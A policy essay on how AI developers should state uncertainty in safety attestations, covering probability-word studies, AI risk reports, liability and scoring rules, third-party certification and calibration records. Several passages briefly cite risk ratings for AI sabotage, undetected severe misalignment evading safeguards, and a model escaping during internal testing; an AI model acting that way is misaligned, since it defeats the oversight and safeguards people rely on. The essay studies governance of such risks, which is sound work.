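Most companies that investigate the source of their conflict minerals cannot determine it. GAO (2016) estimated that, for 2015, 67% of the companies that had carried out a detailed investigation could not confirm the source, and about 97% could not determine whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* put the share that could not determine the origin at 53% for 2022, and GAO put it at 62% for 2023. GAO worded the finding slightly differently each time, but there is little sign of improvement over eight years.

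Companies fail to identify the source of their minerals partly because tracing is difficult. Smugglers mix minerals from different mines, and gold is especially hard to trace. But companies also have little reason to try harder. Kavanagh explains in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that the law does not punish a company for discovering that its purchases supported armed groups. The company only has to report the discovery, which is embarrassing, and it can avoid that embarrassment by saying it could not tell. The SEC has also relaxed enforcement of some of the investigation rules, and this was still in effect in 2026, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

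The GAO figures do not show which companies could not find out and which preferred not to. This is a good argument against accepting "don't know" with no further obligation, since people tend to overuse that answer for reasons economic theory can explain. If an AI developer may answer "undetermined", it should at least have to list the tests it tried, explain what prevented a conclusion and set a date for trying again. This requirement is much closer to New York's form than to the conflict minerals report.

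### How readers understand probability words

A signer who wants to avoid both tax jargon and a bare "don't know" might write that harm is "very unlikely". But readers and experts alike disagree widely about what such words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that the public's estimates for "likely" ran from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less, and the lowest answer among them was 8 slopes in 100. These forecasters may have thought that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high. A safety officer writing about mass-casualty weapons could easily use "likely" in the same way.

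Patients can overestimate the risk of a medicine's side effects when it is described in words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment with 120 people taking statins. Those told that a side effect was "rare" estimated its chance at 18% on average, while those given the equivalent number estimated 2.1%.

Official scales are supposed to give words like "likely" a consistent meaning, but the scales themselves differ. In those compared by *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 60% to 90% for NATO and 55% to 80% for American intelligence agencies.

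In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether the American intelligence scale helps readers. They gave 924 people eight sentences from real intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the official scale, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range printed in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

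One study of how readers interpret probability phrases scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the official range. If a reader thought that "very unlikely" meant 1% to 15%, and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two ranges shared 10 points out of a combined 19, for a score of 53%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this penalised readers who gave a narrower range that lay wholly inside the official one. They rescored the data by the share of each reader's range that fell within the official range.

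| What readers saw | Overlap, original score | Overlap, rescored | Best estimate within the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Both scores favour the brackets by a wide margin. The link did little good because only 47% of those who had one clicked on it. A definition of "very low" in an appendix will probably do no better.

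Wintle and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with sentences from climate reports, in which overlap was 18.5% with a link and only 33.6% with brackets. The IPCC's scale may partly explain this, because its "likely" includes everything that is also "very likely". Readers' beliefs about climate change also affected their answers, and strong views about AI may well affect how people read safety reports.

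Readers disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely", which is awkward for safety statements because they are mostly about things the signer hopes are unlikely. According to the European food authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers of "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range, while readers of "20% chance (unlikely)" erred about equally in both directions. A signer who wants to use both a word and a number should therefore put the number first.

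Mandel and Irwin also warn that when an analyst writes that an attack is "likely (55–80%)", readers may take the range as the analyst's own estimate. The range only defines "likely", and the analyst's estimate might be 75% to 85%. They suggest that organisations consider dropping the words and giving only the analyst's range.

### "Low" and "very low" in AI risk reports

AI developers still mostly use words alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gives no number for any of these risks.

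In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers could tell that the risk had increased, but not whether it had increased by 10% or tenfold. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected another safety report, which had described alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. This was probably a slip, but nobody outside the company could have known which phrase was right or how much difference it made.

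Anthropic's August report raised the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic also wrote that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty, and that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disputes several of those arguments but supports the higher rating because the whole analysis could be wrong.

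That reasoning is sound, because doubt about an argument that a risk is tiny should raise the overall estimate, as Ord and colleagues showed. But one word now covers both the risk and the doubt. In February, Anthropic stated them separately for new weapons, as "low" and "substantial uncertainty". By August, a reader who saw only "low" could not tell whether the company had found more danger or trusted its analysis less.

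Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies of how people understand such phrases and puts "very unlikely" at about 12% and "somewhat likely" at 59%. Together, those figures would imply an alarming 5% chance or so (12% × 41%) that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail, before allowing for the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic presumably means a much smaller chance, but readers have to guess how much smaller.

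Vague words also affect the evidence that goes into a report. For its February conclusion about automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR pointed out that someone who chose it could have meant anything from 0% to 50%. Five employees first gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage. Either change would take almost no effort and would show whether "very low" was what the staff believed.

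### Choosing between the forms

| Form | Example | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | "We are 90% confident that the model cannot give serious help" | Readers have to make their own decisions with it | Hides how much evidence is behind it |
| Range | "Our experts' estimates run from 80% to 95%" | Experts disagree, or the inputs are uncertain | A very wide range commits the signer to little |
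| Named level with a numerical definition | "Level 2: a 1% to 5% chance" | Many signers use one scale, and the law attaches duties to each level | Signers near a boundary feel pressure to choose the better level |
| What would change the signer's mind | "We will withdraw this if an outside team obtains a working protocol" | The evidence is too thin for a useful number | Gives no idea how likely that is |

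A hospital or a government can weigh a single number against its own possible losses, but the number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One officer may reach 90% after six weeks of tests and another after an afternoon's thought, and the second would probably change her estimate much more after one surprising result. A range can show the difference if the signer explains what it covers. "80% to 95%" might be the spread of the experts' opinions, or one person's estimates under pessimistic and optimistic assumptions.

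Named levels suit regulators, who need to impose the same duty for the same finding at every company. The tax scale shows that the law should set the numerical range for each level, with more levels near certainty. "Very low" would work as a level's name if every developer had to use it for the same range.

Statements about what would change a signer's mind are the easiest for outsiders to use when nobody can defend a number. Anthropic's February report comes close to including one. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed their output, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with little oversight. Employees and auditors can monitor how much oversight remains and ask for a new assessment when it falls. The officer could add a number to such a statement to show their current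 confidence.

Many professionals object that numbers make a judgement look like a measurement, and Wintle and colleagues report that organisations often prefer words for this reason. The concern is valid because a figure of 87.3% would suggest a calculation that the officer's team never made.

But words do not remove this problem, because readers attach their own numbers to them, and those numbers vary far more than the signer's doubt justifies. A signer can instead give numbers rounded to the nearest 10%, or to a power of ten for rare events, and say whether each figure was measured or judged. Rounding too coarsely would lose information. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, although people asked for probability words usually produce only five or six.

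Between 2004 and 2011, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit added numbers to their verbal estimates, writing, for example, "It is very unlikely (1/10)" that a country would start a war. Many objected at first, especially to percentages, fearing that readers would think the figures came from scientific measurement. According to Barnes, who promoted the change and so was not a neutral observer, the analysts got used to the numbers, and the unit paid closer attention to the judgements behind them. Scores out of ten were a sensible answer to the analysts' worry, since few readers would mistake "1/10" for the result of a calculation.

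## Liability rules that discourage overclaiming and empty hedging

Clear wording helps readers only if signers have a reason to use it honestly. The safety officer may want to report exactly what she believes, but her employer earns money from a release and can lose money in court, and both affect what it will let her sign.

### When a self-interested company signs

Suppose a company gains B from releasing a model and pays L if the model then causes harm. If the company puts the probability of harm at p, its expected gain from the release is B − pL. A company that cares only about money therefore signs the attestation whenever p is below B/L. With a gain of $100 million and a penalty of $10 billion, it signs only if p is below 1%, so readers can infer from the signature that the company puts the risk below 1%. With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's SB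 53, B/L is 100. The company would then sign even if it were certain of harm, so readers can't infer anything about p from the signature.

A penalty also deters less if the company expects to escape it. If plaintiffs or prosecutors win only one case in ten, the company will treat a $10 billion penalty as $1 billion.

| Penalty (gain from release: $100 million) | Signs if harm is less likely than, when courts always impose the penalty | The same, when courts impose it one time in ten |
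|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Always signs | Always signs |
| $1 billion | 10% | Signs unless harm is certain |
| $10 billion | 1% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If it has $2 billion, raising the penalty above that amount leaves its threshold at 5%. Conscience, reputation and the officer's fear of prosecution lower the threshold, while competition with other developers raises it by making a release more valuable.

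Asking for a number instead of a yes does not fix this if the law punishes only one kind of error. Suppose a regulator permits release at a stated risk of up to 1% and punishes only companies that understated the risk. A company that believes the risk is 0.01% gains nothing by saying so. If harm follows, a report of 0.01% will look terrible in court, while a report of 1% would have protected the company and still allowed the release. So it reports 1%, as does a company that believes the risk is 0.5%. A company that believes the risk is 3% may also report 1% if it wants the release badly enough. The regulator receives many identical reports, much as the SEC receives "undeterminable" filings about conflict minerals.

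### Scoring rules

In theory, a proper scoring rule solves this problem by giving honest reporting the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An officer who states a 10% chance of a security breach scores 0.01 if there is no breach and 0.81 if there is one.

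Let q be the probability she really believes and p the one she states. Her expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by stating what she believes. The squaring matters because, if the rule used the plain gap, an officer who believed 10% would expect a score of 0.10 for saying 0% and a worse 0.18 for saying 10%.

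The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the signer gave to what happened. If the signer states a 10% chance of a breach, the score is about 0.11 if no breach occurs and 2.3 if one does. Stating 0% for something that then happens gives an infinitely bad score. This suits safety statements, because claiming "no risk at all" should be risky for the signer.

Both rules give only weak incentives for accuracy about rare events. If the true chance is 0.1% and the signer reports 1%, her expected Brier score worsens by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, and her expected logarithmic score by about 0.007. Reporting 90% when the true chance is 60% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.09, more than a thousand times as much. If a law charged companies $10 million per point, a tenfold exaggeration of a 0.1% risk would cost about $800 under the Brier rule and $67,000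 under the logarithmic one.

Understating a risk matters more for safety than exaggerating it. Reporting 0.1% when the truth is 1% raises the expected Brier penalty by the same 0.00008, but raises the expected logarithmic penalty by 0.014, twice as much as the exaggeration does. Even so, a $140,000 penalty would not deter a company that needed the lower figure for a release worth $100 million. Scoring rules work best when the event is fairly common, such as outside testers breaking a safeguard within a week, and when nothing else depends on the forecast.

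### Knowing falsehood and deliberate ignorance

Courts use cruder tools. The narrowest rule punishes only signers who knew that their statement was false, so it rewards developers for not finding out. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that its model is dangerous and could settle the question with a $1 million test. If the test shows danger, the developer must either give up a $100 million release or sign a statement it knows is false. Testing therefore costs an honest developer $11 million more on average than not testing.

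Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied the design of a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The lawyer found no problem. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had blinded itself. For the doctrine to apply, the Court said, a defendant must both believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

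An AI company that got a clean opinion from an outside reviewer while withholding its worst test results would be in much the same position as the fryer maker. But the doctrine would not apply to the developer that skipped the $1 million test, because a 10% chance is not a high probability and the Court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which forbade only "knowing" falsehoods in release reports, would have left this gap open.

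### Good faith and what counts as reasonable

SB 53 narrows the gap by excusing a false statement only if it was both sincere and reasonable. This gives developers an incentive to keep the standard of reasonableness low. If none of them runs an expensive test, each can argue that a reasonable developer would not run it.

An American appeals court rejected a similar excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers therefore cannot safely rely on common practice as a defense, though a judge would find it harder to decide which AI test is comparable to the radio.

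A developer can also make itself look reasonable by paying for a favourable opinion. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the U.S. Tax Court accepted reliance on an adviser as a defence only if the adviser was competent, the taxpayer had supplied accurate and complete information, and the taxpayer had actually relied on the advice. The same conditions would suit a developer that defends its attestation by citing an outside evaluation.

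### Forecasts with warnings attached

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a public company's forecast if either the company attached "meaningful" warnings about what could go wrong or investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The obvious way to exploit the first protection is boilerplate, a standard list of warnings that the company prints under everything.

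Courts have been fairly alert to boilerplate warnings. In 2004 an appeals court refused to dismiss a claim against the medical company Baxter, partly because its warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. A New York judge wrote in 1996 that the law does not protect someone who warns a hiking companion about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. But the second protection can still cover a company whose warnings are inadequate. In 2010 another appeals court found American Express's warnings too vague, yet the company won because the investors had not shown that it knew its forecast was false.

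If lawmakers extended this protection to AI, it should cover promises and predictions but not claims about what a model can do today. They could also require each warning to be specific to the model. For example, a developer could write "Our grader misses about one failure in five," which lets readers correct the result, instead of "Evaluations have limitations," which would fit any safety report.

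### Opinions after *Omnicare*

Under *Omnicare*, a company that writes "we believe" is not liable for a sincere opinion just because it proves wrong. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that the company can still be liable if it left out important facts that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the opinion to mean.

The ruling gives honest signers a way to protect themselves. Mondaq's *Context, Reasons, Hedges and Disclaimers* (2015) points out that a company can rely on a weaker basis than investors would expect if it discloses that basis. An officer with a poor basis could make that clear to readers by writing, "I judge the risk to be low, based on two days of automated tests and no expert review."

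Later cases show how much a company can still leave out. The drug maker Sanofi was publicly optimistic about American approval of a multiple sclerosis treatment but did not reveal that the regulator had criticised the design of its trials. In 2016 an appeals court dismissed the investors' case, reasoning that sophisticated investors expect such exchanges with a regulator. The same court was stricter in 2020 with another drug company, NewLink Genetics. It let investors proceed with a claim that an executive had misled them by saying survival times for pancreatic cancer were consistent across all the major studies. The investors had pointed to studies with longer survival.

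By analogy, a developer that writes "all our tests found no serious help" risks liability if one test did find serious help. A developer that omits an expert's doubts about its methods might avoid liability, even though doubts about methods are often the most important ones in AI safety.

A developer can usually reduce its legal risk further by saying less. Courts dismiss phrases such as "we take safety extremely seriously" as puffery, too vague for anyone to rely on. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, though half-truths do. Penalties for false statements therefore work only if the law also specifies what an attestation must contain.

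### Certification as a shield from lawsuits

Some proposals would reward developers for accepting outside inspection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that governments license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join and were certified would gain protection from tort suits (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence) over harm that users caused by misusing their models. They would remain liable for their own conduct, for example if a model escaped during internal testing, and would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

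Ball compares AI models to electricity and telephones. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. About half the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American vaccine injury scheme. But the telephone comparison is flawed, because a developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, while a phone company has no similar control over a conversation.

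A liability shield can lead a company to sign a safety attestation at a higher level of risk. If the shield cuts expected liability from $10 billion to $1 billion, a self-interested company will accept a 10% risk instead of a 1% risk. The public gains only if the audits reduce risk by more than the shield increases it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objects generally that immunity relieves people of the need to act with care and leaves victims to bear their losses.

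The committee was examining a California bill that would have created such a shield. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. Fathom estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to become certifiers.

The liability shield shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May 2025 certification created only a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. The bill stalled in committee later that month. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no shield among the bill's provisions in January 2026, and the industry group TechNet complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives". Governor Newsom signed a further revised version on 9 September 2026.

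| Scheme | Effect of certification in a lawsuit | When the developer loses the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Blocks tort claims over misuse by users | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| SB 813, March 2025 | A defence against injury and property claims | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The court presumes reasonable care | The plaintiff proves otherwise |
| SB 813, as signed | The audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case | No shield to lose |
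| Connecticut's pilot | The developer may use verification as evidence | Recklessness, misleading the verifier or ignoring its corrections |

Connecticut's pilot is due to run from July 2027 to June 2030 with up to five verifiers. Under the plan in the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis of Senate Bill 5, a developer can use the evidence only in private suits over injury or property damage, and only for the kind of harm the verifier assessed. The evidence has no effect when the state brings a case. The legislature moved the pilot into another bill on terms it calls "substantially similar", and Fathom welcomed that bill's passage.

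The Connecticut rule on misleading the verifier is good because a company that overclaims to pass the assessment loses the evidence it was trying to get.

### Who chooses the referee

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one. In Connecticut's version, each would-be verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, so a developer could also look for the most tolerant definition the state has approved. The signed SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), forbids verifiers to accept payment that depends on the result, but they still have an incentive to please clients who might hire them again.

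Supporters reply that competition keeps standards current and costs down, and that the government can punish lax certifiers. Under Ball's proposal, the government can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all its clients then lose their protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball also suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff come from the AI industry.

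The threat is clever but may be too drastic to use. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its indictment over the Enron affair, which left four large audit firms instead of five. Three years later, prosecutors let KPMG settle a tax shelter case without a conviction, and many observers thought they feared losing another firm. A regulator would similarly hesitate to expose half the AI industry to lawsuits at once. A ban on taking new clients would be a more believable punishment.

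Better evidence supports changing who hires the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to pay for their own pollution audits. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. However, pollution is easier to recheck than AI risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

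States can also require audits instead of offering liability protection to developers who volunteer for them. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The lead auditor must sign to certify the results, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

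### A duty to investigate

The developer that skipped its test saved $11 million on average. A legal duty to run the test removes that advantage if the expected fine is larger than the saving. If regulators catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $44 million.

Securities law has long required people who sign offering documents to investigate the claims in them. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a court held an outside director liable for his company's false statements, even though he had joined the board only about a month before the offering, because he had accepted his colleagues' assurances and checked nothing himself.

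Developers could satisfy such a duty with cheap tests they expect to pass. A better rule would also require them to follow up alarming results and to list any test they did not run despite their own experts' recommendation. The second requirement resembles the nuclear laboratory directors' duty to name tests that would be useful.

### Protection for candid disclosure

A developer that investigates properly will find problems, and under Sarbanes-Oxley the companies that admitted problems fared worse than those that kept quiet. American law already deals with similar incentives in other areas. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so companies need not leave a hazard in place to protect their case. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine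 or suspension.

An AI law could provide that a doubt disclosed in an attestation does not, by itself, prove recklessness. This protection should not extend to the decision to release. If a company reported a 10% doubt about a safety claim and then did nothing about it, a plaintiff should still be able to argue that the release was careless. The law would also need to prevent companies from hiding a serious doubt among many trivial ones, for instance by protecting only a short list ranked by importance.

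Protection of this kind has critics in Congress, where some lawmakers want more lawsuits. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft House bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. Protecting candour is compatible with that aim if the law makes it easier to sue over harm but harder to win merely by quoting the developer's candid statements.

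### Giving a hedge a price

Protecting developers who disclose doubts makes hedging easier, so the rules also need to discourage empty hedging. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra was believable partly because the company paused projects and paid for extra monitoring. A regulator could require stronger safeguards, more insurance or a slower release whenever a developer states a higher risk.

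The charge has to work in both directions. If developers only pay a fee that rises with the stated risk, they will understate it. They also need to owe more after a disaster if they had stated a low risk. The logarithmic score does both. At $1 billion per point, it produces these payments:

| Stated chance of disaster | Payment if nothing happens | Payment after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $6.9 billion |
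| 1% | $10 million | $4.6 billion |
| 10% | $105 million | $2.3 billion |

A company that believes the risk is 0.1% but reports 1% pays $6.7 million more on average than if it reported honestly. A company that believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% pays $14 million more, which is not enough to deter it if the lower figure lets it make a release worth $100 million. Charges ten times as high would raise the average cost of that lie to $141 million, but the company would then have to pay $69 billion after a disaster.

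Someone other than the developer may therefore have to hold the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds as a condition of a licence. Investors put up money in advance, collect regular payments from the developer and lose their money if a defined catastrophe happens. Outsiders could also use the bond's price as a second estimate of the risk. If investors demanded payments suited to a 3% risk, a developer that had attested to 0.1% would need to explain the difference. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance scheme with a fee for each large training run, and recommends basing the fee on computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, but the fee would not depend on what the developer attests.

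Private insurers are not ready for this role. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are pulling back because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. The cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature.

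Release conditions could start sooner, since they need no market price. For example, a regulator could let a developer release its model to everyone if it shows good evidence for a 0.1% risk. A developer that states 1% could sell only to vetted customers until further tests brought the figure down. If it stated 1% merely to protect itself in court, it would keep losing sales, which would give it a reason to pay for those tests.

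## Checking stated confidence against the record

A developer that loses sales by exaggerating a risk has a reason to state it honestly, but its honest estimate may still be wrong. Readers can learn how reliable the developer's confidence is only from statements that later prove true or false. They can rarely check an attestation about catastrophe this way, because even a decade without a disaster is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate.

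### Predictions that resolve within months

The officer can attach smaller predictions to her attestation, each with an outcome that readers will know within a year or so. The confidence figures here are invented.

| Prediction | Her confidence | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Hired testers will get past the safeguard on fewer than 1 in 100 attempts in the three months after release | 90% | The testers' log |
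| An outside laboratory that repeats the twelve capability tests will agree with the company on at least eleven | 95% | The laboratory's report |
| Nobody will push this model over the capability threshold within six months by better prompting or further training | 90% | Published results, with a prize for anyone who succeeds |
| The company's next model will stay below the threshold | 70% | The next model's safety report |

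These predictions test parts of her argument for safety. If someone uses a better prompt to push the model over the threshold in the second month, she overestimated how thoroughly her team had tested it, and readers should trust her other estimates a little less.

A prediction about a developer's next model can resolve quickly. Astra was below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, but its successor, released eleven weeks later, was rated High. If OpenAI had published a probability that the successor would stay below High, readers could now score it. OpenAI described only Astra, so the change in rating is not evidence about its calibration.

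Each prediction needs a date, a measure and a judge from outside the company. It also needs to be tied to a specific version of the threshold, because companies revise their thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that the bar for loosening such rules should be much higher than it is, especially when a company loosens them in response to a pending event. A company that redefines a threshold should still have to score its old predictions under the old definition.

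The company partly controls some outcomes. It can delay its next model until a prediction expires, or hire weak testers. The officer should therefore agree on the testers and their working hours before she signs, and a prediction about the next model should go unscored if it expires before the company releases one.

### How many predictions readers need

Suppose a signer makes ten statements, each with 95% confidence. If she is calibrated, the probability that all ten prove true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If only 85% of her statements tend to prove true, the probability is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. A calibrated signer is thus only about three times as likely to have a perfect record. A reader who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be about 75% sure that she is calibrated after seeing a perfect record.

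To do better, the reader can set a cut-off and suspect any signer whose share of true statements falls below it. Suppose the reader wants to suspect a calibrated signer wrongly at most 5% of the time, and to catch an 85% signer at least 80% of the time. The usual approximation treats the share of true statements as following a bell curve, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n statements. The cut-off then has to lie 1.645 standard errors below 95% and 0.84 standard errors above 85%, so the two distances together must fill the gap between the rates:

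1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05/n) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15/n) = 0.95 − 0.85

Solving this gives n ≈ 44, so the reader needs roughly 45 resolved statements. The approximation is slightly optimistic this close to 100%. A reader who suspects anyone with five or more wrong out of 45 will catch the 85% signer about 83% of the time, but will also wrongly suspect a calibrated signer about 7% of the time.

Smaller errors take much longer to detect:

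| Stated confidence | True rate | Resolved statements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | About 45 |
| 99% | 95% | About 75 |
| 95% | 90% | About 150 |

A company that released four models a year and attached five predictions to each would need more than two years to collect 45. Its officer might well have changed jobs by then, so it makes sense to keep separate records for the officer and the company.

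### Pooling and padding

Five companies that each made nine predictions a year would together produce 45 a year. Regulators could use the pooled record to learn how often statements made with 95% confidence prove true across the industry. If only 85% did, a hospital could read a new "95%" from any company as 85% until that company had a long enough record of its own to justify a different figure.

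However, pooling can hide one bad company among several good ones. If four companies are right 95% of the time and the fifth only 65%, the average is 89%, which makes all five look mildly overconfident. Companies' predictions also tend to fail together. If a single new trick defeats everyone's safeguards in the same month, five wrong predictions have one cause. If the five companies' predictions always succeeded or failed together, 45 predictions would provide no more evidence than nine.

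A company can also improve its record by adding easy predictions. Suppose it makes 20 difficult predictions at 95% confidence, and 14 come true. It then adds 80 predictions that nobody doubts, such as that next month the model will still refuse a plainly worded request for nerve gas. It labels these 95% too, and all 80 come true. Its record is now 94 out of 100, which looks almost perfectly calibrated, although it was right on only 70% of the difficult predictions.

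The best defence against developers choosing easy questions is to let someone else choose them. A regulator or outside evaluator could give the same list to every developer and to a panel of independent forecasters. Easy questions would then earn a developer no credit, because the panel would get them right too, and a proper scoring rule could measure how far the developer's forecasts beat the panel's. The list should be public from the start so that no developer can drop the questions it forecast badly.

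### How well calibrated executives and experts are

The best evidence about people like these signers comes from finance chiefs, who also sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed more than 13,300 stock market forecasts executives made over ten years. Executives gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's return, but the return fell within that range only 36% of the time.

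The ten years included the financial crisis, which few people expected, but finance chiefs also substantially underestimated the market's swings in calmer periods, according to McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, a textbook note on the study. The 13,300 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because executives who answered at the same time were forecasting the same market. Even so, the gap between 80% and 36% is too large to blame on a few bad years.

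*The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up study, found that finance chiefs widened their ranges after the market landed outside them, but they had started out so overconfident that the wider ranges were still too narrow. This is a reason to publish the scores, since a signer who sees her own misses may correct only part of the error, and readers who see them can adjust for the rest.

Ben-David and colleagues also found that executives who were overconfident about the market were overconfident about their own firms. That supports using a signer's predictions about bypass rates to judge their confidence on other subjects, though estimating the chance of a biological attack is very different from predicting next year's profits.

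A reader could quickly detect errors as large as the finance chiefs'. Suppose a signer makes ten independent predictions at 80% confidence, and the reader suspects overconfidence if at least five are wrong. The reader would have about an 89% chance of catching a signer who is right only 36% of the time, and about a 3% chance of wrongly suspecting a calibrated one. Ten predictions are too few, however, to distinguish a calibrated signer from a slightly overconfident one.

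Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which is a more worrying mistake. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In a study published that year, biosecurity experts typically expected AI to match a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test around 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

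Both groups expected AI to take longer to gain an ability than it did, and this kind of error makes a "ruled out" finding wrong. Two milestones are too few to show how biased any individual expert is. The biosecurity experts also estimated that such an AI system would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, but nobody can check that figure against an outcome.

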